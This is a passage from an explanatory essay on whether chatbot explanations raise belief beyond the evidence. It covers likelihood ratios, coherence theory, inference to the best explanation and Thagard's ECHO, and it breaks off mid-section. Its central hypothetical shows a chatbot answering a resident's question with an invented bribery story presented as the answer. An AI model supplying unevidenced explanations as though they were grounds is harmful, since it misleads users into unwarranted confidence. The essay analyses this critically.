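# AI-generated explanations and belief: coherence versus evidence

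## What separates an explanation from evidence?

A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce an explanation of almost anything a user asks about. Given a few unconnected facts, it will usually produce an account that fits them all together. Such an account can make a claim easier to understand and accept without adding any reason to think it is true. How often this happens, and when it is a mistake, are questions for psychology and philosophy as much as for computer science.

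In a hypothetical case, a plant beside a river gets new owners, fish die in the river, and the local inspector resigns. A nearby resident tells a chatbot these three facts and asks whether the plant is dumping waste. The chatbot answers that the owners dumped waste and paid the inspector to ignore it. It has only those facts to go on, with no water samples, company records or news reports. The answer adds no evidence, but it makes the facts fit together, so the resident may well come away surer that the plant is dumping waste.

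### Credence, evidence and coherence

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose the resident's credence that the plant is dumping rose from 0.3 to 0.6 after the chatbot answered. That rise is a fact about the resident's psychology, but whether it should have happened depends on whether the resident received any evidence.

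Evidence for a claim is information that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines the likelihood ratio as the first probability divided by the second. Suppose a laboratory finds an industrial solvent in a river just below a plant suspected of dumping waste. The probability of that finding might be 0.6 if the plant is dumping and 0.03 if it is not, since solvent can reach a river in other ways. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 divided by 0.03, or 20, which counts as moderate support on the verbal scale in the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). A ratio of 1 means the finding supports neither possibility over the other.

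The chatbot's answer does badly on this test. A chatbot with nothing but the resident's message to work from would produce much the same story whether or not the plant was dumping, so the ratio for the story is about 1. (Had the chatbot searched the web and found a pollution notice, its answer would have passed on some evidence, but the evidence would have been the notice.)

The dead fish are evidence of dumping, though perhaps not much, because fish die more often in rivers that someone is poisoning. But the resident had that evidence before asking and should already have counted it. The inspector's resignation is probably weaker evidence, because the bribe that explains it in the story would also have explained the inspector staying in the job.

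The answer did add coherence, the degree to which a set of claims support or explain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces an influential definition to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 called a set of claims coherent if each claim is more probable given all the others. The entry's example is three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. None of these follows logically from the other two, but any two make the third more likely.

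The resident's three facts hardly cohere on their own, since a change of ownership does little to make a resignation more likely. They cohere quite well once the dumping and the bribe are added, but they cohere just as well with a drought and no dumping. In that story, low water made the plant unprofitable, so the old owners sold it. The low water also starved the fish of oxygen, and the inspector resigned because he was overwhelmed by complaints about dry wells. Philosophers call this problem the alternative systems objection: for any coherent set of beliefs, there may be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it.

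Most defenders of coherence respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. On the more modest version of the view, coherence can strengthen claims that already have some support of their own, but it cannot create that support. The fish deaths and the resignation have such support because people saw them happen, but the bribe has none.

### Two questions in one "why"

An explanation is an account of why or how something would be so, and it may or may not contain evidence that it is so. The standard way to tell explanation from evidence is by the question each answers. Mayes (2010), in *Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning*, imagines someone remarking that a dog has a broken leg. A listener who doubts it will ask "How do you know?" and want evidence, such as the fact that the dog puts no weight on the leg. Mayes calls this reply an argument.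 If the listener can already see that the leg is broken, they will ask "How did it happen?" and want a cause, and a reply such as "a car hit the dog" is an explanation.

"Why?" can be a request for either an explanation or evidence. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel separated the two uses by what they presuppose. "Why do the planets move in ellipses?" presupposes that they do, whereas "Why?" in reply to "He must have died of a heart attack" is a request for grounds to believe the claim and doesn't presuppose that it is true. The resident wanted grounds for believing that dumping had occurred, but the chatbot explained how it came about and went unpunished, which makes sense only once the dumping is known to have occurred.

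Mayes thinks that compelling explanations are dangerous for this reason. One example is the claim that raising the minimum wage harms the poor because employers respond by sacking some workers and demanding more from the rest. Readers with no settled view may find this persuasive even though it contains no data on wages and jobs. They can catch the error by asking "How do you know?" and checking whether the proposed reason works as an answer. Anyone who doubts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment will doubt just as much that employers respond to it by firing people. Mayes describes the passage as "an explanation trying to do an argument's work", and in a draft of the same article suggested calling the error the "Fallacy of the Convincing Explanation". The river story fails in the same way, because the only answer it offers to how anyone knows the plant is dumping is that the owners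 paid the inspector to ignore it, and the bribe is at least as doubtful as the dumping.

Explanations can still be useful. Mayes also considers studies that link diet drinks with weight gain. The finding is so odd that many readers will doubt the studies until they hear that people who order a diet drink may feel entitled to a bigger helping of food. By Mayes's account, this explanation adds no evidence, but it makes the existing evidence easier to accept by placing the result in a causal pattern the reader can follow. The bribe does something similar for a resident who was thinking that an inspector would surely have noticed. It answers that objection, but only by adding a second claim that has no evidence to support it.

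Hempel saw a closer tie between the two questions. On his account, an explanation derives an event from particular facts and general laws, so anyone who knew them would have expected the event. An adequate answer to "why is it so?" is therefore also a potential answer to "what grounds are there for believing it?". But an adequate explanation must have true premises. Hempel also allowed for potential explanations, which have the right form but may have false premises, and the chatbot's story is at best one of these. It would lead us to expect dead fish if the owners had dumped poisonous waste, but the resident was asking whether they had.

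Some cases also strain Hempel's claim even when the premises are true. Trudy Govier (1987), in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, takes one from the philosopher Michael Scriven. When someone with syphilis develops paresis, a disease of the brain, the syphilis explains it, but the infection is a poor basis for predicting paresis in a given patient because few people with syphilis develop it. In another case, doctors are nearly always right about which children will catch measles. A doctor's prediction is then a good reason to expect that Susan will catch it, but doesn't explain why she does.

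Govier still accepts that one text can answer both questions. Her best example is a 1971 report's claim that the public could still shape cable television, partly because governments had a history of regulating broadcasting and partly because cable did not yet have large vested interests. Those considerations are reasons to believe the claim and also explain why it was true. The logician S. N. Thomas thought such passages justified dropping the distinction between explanation and argument. Govier keeps it because different things make a passage good in each role. An argument needs premises that its audience already finds more certain than the conclusion. The chatbot could have met that condition if it had found a maintenance log recording that the new owners switched off the waste treatment in March. The resident would then have had both an explanation of how waste was getting into the river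 and grounds for thinking that it was.

Govier and Mayes differ over how to sort the unclear cases. For Mayes, the assumptions of whoever produced the reasoning decide whether it is an argument or an explanation. This rule is awkward to apply to text from a language model, whose assumptions, if it has any, are hard to establish. Govier considers the audience, which may be lured into supposing that something it had not accepted is true when it receives an explanation of it. The resident can usefully ask which question needed an answer.

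### From the best explanation to the truth

There is a respectable route from explanation back to belief, and the river story looks a little like it. In Mayes's wage example the doubtful claim is the thing explained. In the river example the doubtful claim also does some explaining, since dumping would account for the fish, and everyone agrees that the fish are dead. Reasoning from an accepted fact to whatever best explains it is called inference to the best explanation. Govier counts it as a form of argument, and so do Bodlović and Lewiński (2024), in *How do Explanations Justify?*, who compare several versions of it. The one they draw from the philosopher Gilbert Harman would run like this for the river:

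- The plant has changed hands, fish have died and the inspector has resigned.
- Dumping and bribery would explain all this.
- They would explain it better than any other hypothesis would.
- Therefore the owners dumped waste and bribed the inspector.

The resident supplied the argument's first premise and the chatbot supplied the second. Neither compared the hypothesis with its rivals, which Harman held one must be able to reject before drawing the conclusion. Drought has not been ruled out. An older version of the argument, from C. S. Peirce, omits the comparison and concludes only that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. The chatbot's answer supports about that much, which is a reason to test the water.

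In its guideline for forensic scientists, ENFSI reserves the word "explanation" for accounts that someone generates after seeing the findings, such as "The mark could have been made by the defendant's shoe." It warns that these may be obvious, speculative or fanciful. Practitioners may offer investigators a range of explanations, but doing so does not evaluate how strongly the findings support any of them. For that, practitioners need to assess how probable the findings are under each of at least two competing propositions. They should also write down what they would expect to find under each proposition before they examine anything, which helps keep the results from influencing their expectations. The chatbot's story was produced after the facts and included only one proposition.

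### Two things called an AI explanation

An "AI explanation" can be an account of the world, like the story about the owners and the inspector, or an account of why the model gave its answer. Researchers who work on making AI systems understandable usually mean the second kind. In the user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, people checked factual claims with a model's help. Everyone saw the claim, the model's verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the uncertainty, and some neither. The explanations were highlights, ordinary prose or a chain of thought (a written sequence of reasoning steps).

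In the river case, an explanation of the model's reasoning might be that it judged dumping likely because the resignation followed soon after the sale. That explanation could be perfectly accurate and still give the resident almost no reason to believe the answer. The two kinds of explanation also blur in practice, since a model asked to justify a verdict will often do so with a story about the world. Both kinds matter here when they change how strongly a reader believes a claim. Whether an account of the model's workings is faithful matters only so far as it bears on that belief.

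### The hypothesis and how it could fail

The hypothesis is that explanations from language models raise readers' confidence in the claims they explain, that they do so by making the claims fit together, and that confidence rises more than the evidence justifies. Any one of these three parts could be false even if the other two held in some other setting, so each needs its own test.

There is evidence that explanations often change people's credence in an answer, but they might not raise it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. The ratings shifted when people read a model's rationale for an answer, against it, or both, even though people hardly need a machine's advice on such everyday matters. But in the fact-checking study, explanations did not increase over-reliance, which means going along with a model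 when it is wrong, compared with no explanation. Over-reliance is a cruder measure than credence, since a person can become more confident without changing a decision. The result therefore doesn't rule out a rise in credence, but it is a reason not to assume one.

Something other than the explanation's coherence might raise the resident's belief. If the chatbot had mentioned a solvent reading, the resident might have responded to that reading more than to the story around it. People may also defer to a chatbot because it has been right before or because it writes confidently. Comparing an explanation with a bare verdict cannot separate these effects; an experiment would have to vary the explanation's coherence while holding the evidence fixed. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* often used the available evidence to spot persuasive but misleading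 explanations, so at least some readers do not rely on coherence alone.

Raising one's credence in a claim because an explanation fits the facts is not always a mistake. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), describes studies in which people had to explain why a woman was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. They strongly preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to a combination of a stomach virus, mononucleosis and a lack of exercise. Lombrozo points out that if the candidate causes are all rare and about equally common, one of them is more probable than three at once. An explanation can also show readers that facts they already knew bear on a claim in a way they had missed, in which case a higher credence may correct an earlier underestimate. Probability theory can show when coherence justifies a higher credence, but experiments are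 needed to explain why people so readily raise theirs when it doesn't.

Explanations are worrying when they are persuasive but false. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which adversarial explanations, built to mislead, could persuade people more than accurate explanations or no explanation. A resident given such an explanation would have been better off with an unexplained "yes" from the chatbot and continued doubt about how it knew.

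## When should a coherent explanation make a claim more probable?

Adding the bribe to the river story made the other facts fit together better, but it also made the whole story less likely to be true. Suppose that, given everything the resident knows, the probability that the plant is dumping waste is 0.2, and the probability that the owners bribed the inspector if it is dumping is 0.3. The probability of both dumping and bribery is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. It can't exceed the probability of dumping alone, because every case of dumping with bribery is also a case of dumping.

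The philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in *What Price Coherence?* (1994) that coherence is not "truth conducive", meaning that a more coherent set of beliefs need not be more likely to be true. People can often make a set of beliefs more coherent by adding one that explains some of the others. But unless the new belief follows from the old ones, the larger set is more likely to contain a mistake. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes their example of a detective who suspects a man called Dunnit of murder. Dunnit had a motive and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it, but another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the distant witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but there are more of them, so it is less probable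 that they are all true.

### One belief or the whole set

Merricks accepts Klein and Warfield's arithmetic but thinks they should have considered the probability of each belief rather than of the whole set. The reason is that people want to have true beliefs, not only to avoid false ones, which they could do best by believing almost nothing. Learning of the twin makes none of the detective's beliefs less probable, and it makes Dunnit's guilt more probable because the alibi no longer holds.

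Klein and Warfield's standard would also rule out far more than explanations. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, point out that if nobody should add a belief that makes the whole set less probable, nobody should add any belief that is less than certain. Nobody should then believe that a card drawn at random from a full pack won't be the king of hearts, even though that belief has a probability of about 0.98. They are arguing against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who used similar reasoning to claim that a theory gains no support from explaining more.

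So the figure of 0.06 is a reason for the resident to be less confident in the chatbot's whole story than in the claim that the plant is dumping, but it is no reason to doubt that claim.

Merricks's reply doesn't help the chatbot's case. The bribe would support the dumping much as the twin supports Dunnit's guilt, but the detective had evidence of the twin, and the resident has none of the bribe. Suppose the probability that the owners would have bribed the inspector even if they weren't dumping is 0.02. Learning that they had paid a bribe would then raise the probability of dumping from 0.2 to 0.79, and learning that they hadn't would lower it to 0.15. A resident who has learned neither has to average the two figures, weighting them by the probabilities that a bribe was and wasn't paid. The average is 0.2, so thinking of the bribe doesn't change the probability of dumping.

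### Counting the reports as evidence

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson gave a different reply to Klein and Warfield in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a simpler example. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Leaving aside the fact that people reported them, the three claims are less likely to all be true than the first two. But the fact that three people made these reports is also evidence. Bovens and Olsson showed that when this evidence is included, a larger and more coherent set of claims can be more probable than the smaller set it extends.

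For example, suppose that half the animals Tweety might be are birds, half cannot fly, 2% are flightless birds and 1% are penguins. Suppose also that each person is ten times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false, and that none of them influences the others. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.02. It rises to about 0.17 after Jane and Carl speak. After Rick speaks, the probability that all three reports are true is about 0.48.

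Rick's report raises the probability because Rick is a separate source who would probably not have said "penguin" if Tweety were something else. If Jane had merely suggested a penguin to reconcile her report with Carl's, the three claims would have fitted together just as well, but the probability that they were all true would have been only about 0.09. Like Jane's suggestion, the bribe in the chatbot's explanation fits the other claims but doesn't come from a separate source.

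### Witnesses who agree

In his 1946 book, C. I. Lewis explained why coherence can matter by imagining several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each deserves little trust alone, but if they were all making it up, their stories would probably differ. Their agreement is therefore hard to explain unless the story is true.

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche, 2010) describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness has a 0.2 chance of knowing who did it and otherwise names a suspect at random. A witness will then name Smith with probability 0.28 if Smith is guilty and 0.08 if not, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Although each witness is unreliable, four who agree make a strong case, because the first report naming Smith raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.28, the second raises it to 0.58,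 the third to 0.83 and the fourth to 0.94.

Lewis insisted that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Without it, he thought, their agreement would be no more evidence of truth than the coherence of a novel, which gives nobody a reason to think its events happened. Laurence BonJour, a leading defender of coherence theories, disagreed in 1985. He argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses would make truth-telling the only available explanation, even if they were all habitual liars.

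Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that Lewis was right under two natural assumptions, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let A be the claim that Smith is guilty, and let E1 and E2 be the two witnesses' reports that Smith is guilty. P(A | E1) is the probability of A given E1.

- Conditional independence: once it is settled whether A is true, one witness's report has no effect on the probability of the other's.
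- No individual credibility: P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A), so neither report alone makes any difference to A.

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds on A after both reports:

P(A | E1, E2) / P(not-A | E1, E2) = [P(A) / P(not-A)] × [P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A)] × [P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, not-A)]

The reports are conditionally independent, so we can drop E1 from the last bracket, which becomes P(E2 | A) / P(E2 | not-A). A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged must be equally probable whether A is true or false, so the last two brackets both equal 1. The reports therefore leave the odds unchanged, and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A). Each additional witness also multiplies the odds by 1, so if twenty people with no individual credibility all name Smith, the probability that Smith did it is still 0.1.

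This is hard to accept, partly because it is easy to imagine witnesses who do have individual credibility. Suppose that each witness is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always lies, and that liars choose at random among the nine innocent suspects. A report naming Smith is then nine times as probable if Smith is guilty. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. As Roche explains, following Shogenji and Olsson, the reports are worthless only if each witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche doubts that a coherence theory of justification has to work under that condition. It might be enough for it to work when we don't know how reliable the sources are.

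Huemer himself later decided that he had not refuted coherence theories. In a summary of his 2011 paper *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that conditional independence is stricter than they need. They need only say that once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if A is false. He also proposes a different test for lacking individual credibility, on which one witness's assertion leaves A's probability unchanged if the other witness doesn't join in. Agreement can raise the probability of A under these conditions without any contradiction. The price, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a departure from the usual ways of expressing independence and worthless testimony in probability theory. (Ted Poston has argued that the original result depends on the probabilistic framework and doesn't carry over to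 Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence.)

### What the impossibility theorems prove

If agreement can strengthen reports that already have some credibility, one might expect that the more coherent the reports are, the more probable they become. Testing this requires a measure of coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed one in 1999:

C(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

The measure is 1 when neither claim affects the other's probability, and above 1 when each makes the other more probable. With the figures above, the overall probability of bribery is 0.076, so dumping and bribery score 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.076), or about 3.9. They cohere well, though the probability that both are true is only 0.06.

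Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive*, gives a sharper case, in which the more coherent pair of claims is far less probable. On Shogenji's measure, two claims that are certain to be true have a coherence of 1, whereas two equivalent claims with a probability of 0.1 each have a coherence of 10. Shogenji had noticed the problem, and replied that a fair comparison would involve only sets whose members' individual probabilities have the same product. Among such sets, more coherence does mean a higher joint probability. Olsson objects that this product is part of the measure, so holding it fixed is like studying how people's whole way of life affects their blood pressure while making them all eat the same food. He also objects that Shogenji compares bare claims, when the question is how probable claims are given that someone believes them.

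Other measures might do better, but two theorems rule out a general solution, even when the reports are conditionally independent, each has some credibility, and the reports being compared are equally reliable. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that, for some pairs of three-part stories, which story is more probable depends on how reliable the reports are. The table gives an invented pair. Its last two rows show the probability that the whole story is true once each part has been reported, first when a report is twice as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false, and then when it is ten times as likely.

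| | Story X | Story Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one part false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two parts false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three parts false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Whole story true, after weak reports (ratio 2) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Whole story true, after strong reports (ratio 10) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Story X is more probable than Story Y when the reports are weak, but less probable when they are strong. A measure of coherence based only on the stories' content has to rank them the same way in both cases. One case will therefore always be a counterexample, because the story ranked as more coherent will be the less probable one.

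Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who make the same report. His theorem covers any measure of coherence whose score for their agreement can vary with the probabilities involved. For any such measure, one can set the probability that the witnesses are reliable so that a higher score goes with a lower probability that the report is true.

The theorems show that greater coherence doesn't guarantee greater probability, even between otherwise similar sets of independent and somewhat credible reports. Greater coherence could still usually be a sign of greater probability. Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is also more probable in most cases. Incoherence is also often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

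Critics have mostly attacked the proofs' assumptions. Huemer rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on content. He argues that when two witnesses independently assert the same thing, their agreement can support it, but one witness who asserts it twice adds no further support, even though the content is the same in both cases. He also thinks that a fair comparison between two sets of claims should match the prior probability of each claim with that of its counterpart in the other set. With that condition added, the proofs no longer hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding conditions risks making coherence truth conducive merely by definition.

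### A story with one author

The chatbot is like Huemer's witness who repeats himself. It wrote its statements about the dumping and the bribe to fit together, so their agreement is not like that of two independent witnesses. A language model generates text a little at a time, and what it has already written affects what it writes next. Once it had written that the owners dumped waste, it would probably have gone on to explain the inspector's silence even if they had dumped nothing.

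In the formula for two witnesses, P(E2 | E1, A) is then about the same as P(E2 | E1, not-A), so the second statement multiplies the odds of A by about 1. This fails even Huemer's relaxed condition for agreement to count. Both sides of the dispute over coherence theories should therefore agree that the fit between the chatbot's statements adds almost no support for A.

The story could still count as a single report with some credibility of its own. A model's training text contains much about what kills fish, and the model may have produced dumping rather than drought as the explanation because deaths like these usually have that cause. If so, the resident has learned something new, but should count that information only once, however many details the chatbot builds on it. Further support would have to come from sources that don't depend on the chatbot, such as a laboratory report or a former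 employee. If the local newspaper ran the same theory because its reporter had asked the same chatbot, the article would add no evidence.

### A model that can explain anything

Suppose the resident now says to a model, "Explain why the plant is dumping waste", and gets a good explanation. How much this should change the resident's credence depends on how often the model would produce an equally good explanation for a true claim and how often it would do so for a false claim.

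Take a fluent model that produces a good explanation with probability 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. With a prior probability of 0.2, Bayes's theorem gives:

P(claim | explanation) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.196 / 0.956 ≈ 0.205

The resident's credence should hardly move. Now take a more selective model, perhaps one that has to work from documented facts and can admit that it has found no good explanation. If it succeeds with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, the result is:

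P(claim | explanation) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Credence in the claim should more than double, although it is still more likely false than true. The selective model is slightly worse at explaining true claims, but its explanations are much better evidence because it so often fails to explain false ones.

Neither calculation includes the quality of the prose. Even if the two explanations were identical, the resident should respond to them differently if they came from models that differ this much in how often they can explain true and false claims. A researcher could estimate these rates by asking a model to explain many claims already known to be true or false and comparing how often it succeeds with each group. The resident can't learn them by reading one explanation more carefully.

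To justify doubling their credence from 0.3 to 0.6, a resident would need an explanation with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The fluent model's ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, which would justify a rise only to about 0.31. Even the selective model's ratio of 3 would justify only 0.56.

A failure by the fluent model would be more informative. The model fails with probability 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, so a failure should lower the resident's credence from 0.2 to about 0.09. People who ask such a model for an explanation will rarely see it fail.

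### Whether explaining well is itself evidence

In these calculations, an explanation's weight as evidence depends only on how probable it was that the model would produce it. Defenders of inference to the best explanation think this leaves out one reason to believe that the plant is dumping, namely that dumping would explain the dead fish well.

Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, argue that once we have taken an observation into account, learning that a hypothesis would explain it doesn't change the hypothesis's probability. If H is the hypothesis, O the observation, and E the fact that H would explain O if both were true, then their thesis is that P(H | O and E) = P(H | O).

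Roche and Sober's main example concerns smoking. *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (Lange 2023) discusses a version in which 30% of a large random sample of people over 50 smoked heavily before that age, but 70% of those with lung cancer did. On learning that Joe, who was not in the sample, has lung cancer, we should raise our credence that he was a heavy smoker from about 0.3 to about 0.7. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer and that a gene might cause both. If we then learn that Fisher was wrong and that smoking would explain Joe's cancer, Roche and Sober say that our credence should stay where it is, because we already knew what to expect from the frequencies.

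In the river example, this would mean that the resident should decide how strongly the dead fish support the dumping claim, and should not then raise the claim's probability further because dumping would explain them.

Climenhaga (2016) argues in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation* that the thesis fails even for smoking. If smoking and cancer had no explanatory connection, so that neither caused the other and nothing caused both, the pattern in the sample would be a fluke, and Joe's cancer would not be evidence about whether he smoked. The inference from his cancer to his smoking therefore depends on a connection being probable, and learning that there is one should make us more confident that he smoked. This increase in confidence is smaller when the sample is larger, because a pattern in a large sample is less likely to be a fluke.

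McCain and Poston (2014) defended explanation in another way, arguing that it can make a credence more stable without making it higher. In their example, Sally and Tom draw five blue balls and five red balls from an urn, so both give the next ball a 0.5 probability of being blue. Sally also knows that balls of this kind explode if anyone stores the two colours in unequal numbers. If the next ten balls are all blue, Tom should change his estimate but Sally shouldn't. Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, reply that Sally's knowledge about the explosions is enough to make her credence stable, and that the further fact that it explains the even split adds nothing. Whoever is right, Sally knows that her explanation is true. The resident doesn't know whether the bribe explanation is true, so that explanation can't stabilise the resident's credence in the same way.

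*Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"* (Lange, 2020) offers the most developed account of how the quality of an explanation could make a hypothesis more probable without breaking the rules of Bayesian reasoning. In Lange's example, several people fall ill with the same uncommon symptom, and investigators trace it to tainted food they all ate. This discovery gives us some reason to expect a common cause when another group develops similar symptoms. A hypothesis that proposes a common cause then becomes more probable because it offers the kind of explanation we have reason to expect.

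Lange thinks the same kind of reasoning favoured Copernicus. Planets such as Mars are brightest when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. If the Earth orbits the Sun, this follows from the geometry, because the Earth is closest to the planet when it lies between the planet and the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could match the observations only if each planet's motion was exactly synchronised with the Sun's, for no common reason. Experience of other common causes made this unexplained synchrony look suspicious.

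On this account, there is no fixed list of features that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity might count for a hypothesis in physics but against one in sociology, where simple explanations have often turned out to be oversimplified. Lange also argues that explanation can matter both in itself and because of background beliefs, making Roche and Sober's choice between the two a false one. Even the smoking example relies on a belief about explanation, since the sample would be no guide to Joe if we thought he was an alien whose reasons for smoking had nothing to do with ours.

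Lange's argument is persuasive, but it gives little support to a chatbot that has only the resident's three facts. Lange holds that the quality of an explanation counts only where experience gives us reason to expect an explanation of that kind. If investigators had traced dead fish below other newly sold plants to dumping, the resident would have such a reason, and the story would deserve more belief because it fits the pattern. The resident could ask to see those investigations as evidence.

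*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* separates credence from outright belief, using a case adapted from the philosopher Lara Buchak in which either Jake or Barbara stole a phone. If the only evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, credence in Jake's guilt should be about 0.91, but it still seems wrong to believe outright that he did it. If the evidence is instead that the phone held proof of Jake's involvement in a crime, the same credence does seem to justify the belief. The paper attributes the difference to the motive, which helps us understand why the phone is missing. If this is right, an explanation can help to justify a belief without making it more probable. That would not justify raising the resident's credence, and in Jake's case too, the motive came with evidence.

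### Seeing what the evidence already implied

The discussion so far has assumed that readers have already worked out what their evidence implies. Standard Bayesian theory makes this assumption, which philosophers call logical omniscience, but no real person meets it. Roche and Sober accept that without it, learning that a hypothesis would explain an observation might raise the hypothesis's probability by revealing that one logically implies the other. They would attribute the increase to the logical relation, but a reader who had missed that relation still learns of it from the explanation.

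Suppose the resident has noticed that lorries no longer collect waste from the plant and that the plant is as busy as ever, but has never put the two facts together. The resident mentions both to the chatbot, which points out that the waste must be going somewhere. If the two facts together are four times as probable when the plant is dumping as when it isn't, the resident's credence should rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The resident is right to become more confident even though the chatbot has supplied no new evidence, because 0.2 was too low for someone who already knew both facts.

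This rise depends on facts that the resident can check without the chatbot, and it would be just as justified if the chatbot had never mentioned a bribe. But a resident who had already taken the lorries into account should stay at 0.2.

The same kind of help can also lower credence. The resident may know that fish died upstream of the plant too, where its waste could not have reached them. If those upstream deaths are four times as probable without dumping as with it, they cancel the effect of the lorries, and credence should return to 0.2. A chatbot asked only to explain the dumping may never mention them.

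## Why do people believe a claim more once it has been explained?

Under probability theory, the resident has no reason to think dumping is more likely after the chatbot suggests a bribe. But many experiments find that people become more confident in a claim after they explain it or hear someone else explain it. Psychologists offer several reasons. People may accept whichever claims fit together best, they may have to treat a claim as true briefly to explain it, or they may take a good explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

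### A network of explanations

The most exact account of how people might judge fit is the theory of explanatory coherence, in which claims cohere when one explains another or when they explain something together. Its author, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists seven principles:

1. Symmetry: coherence and incoherence run both ways. If dumping coheres with the dead fish, the dead fish cohere with dumping.
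2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
3. Analogy: if two similar hypotheses explain two similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other, and so do the facts.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
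5. Contradiction: claims that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition: hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a claim is depends on how well it coheres with the rest. If many relevant observations remain unexplained, a hypothesis that explains only a few of them becomes less acceptable.

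The theory assumes that hypotheses explaining the same fact normally compete. A meteorite and a falling sea level could both have helped kill off the dinosaurs, but scientists treat them as rivals because both would explain the extinction and neither explains the other. Thagard also restricts the second principle to explanations that scientists actually propose. Otherwise general relativity would cohere with today's baseball scores, since the two together imply the motions of the planets. That restriction excludes less with a chatbot, which will propose an explanation linking almost any two claims when asked.

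Thagard's computer program, ECHO, applies these principles. A user tells it which hypotheses explain which observations. ECHO then creates a unit for each claim, an excitatory link (one with a positive weight) between claims that cohere, and an inhibitory link (one with a negative weight) between claims that incohere. Each observation also has an excitatory link to a special evidence unit, whose activation stays at 1. The other units start at 0, and ECHO updates them all at once, over and over, until they settle somewhere between −1 (full rejection) and 1 (full acceptance). The rule is:

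net_j = Σ_i w_ij × a_i(t)

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − θ) + net_j × (1 − a_j(t)), if net_j is above 0

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − θ) + net_j × (a_j(t) + 1), otherwise

Here a_j(t) is the activation of unit j after t updates, w_ij is the weight of the link between units i and j, and θ is a decay rate. By default, excitatory links have a weight of 0.04, inhibitory links −0.06, and θ is 0.05. An observation therefore rises from 0 to 0.04 on the first update, and a hypothesis that explains it rises to 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, on the second. As activation builds up, competing hypotheses reduce each other's activation.

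### Adding the bribe

Suppose the resident starts with two observations, the dead fish and the inspector's resignation. Either dumping or a heat wave would explain the fish, and an ordinary retirement would explain the resignation. This network has six links. Two connect the observations to the evidence unit, three connect the hypotheses to the observations they explain, and one inhibitory link connects dumping and the heat wave.

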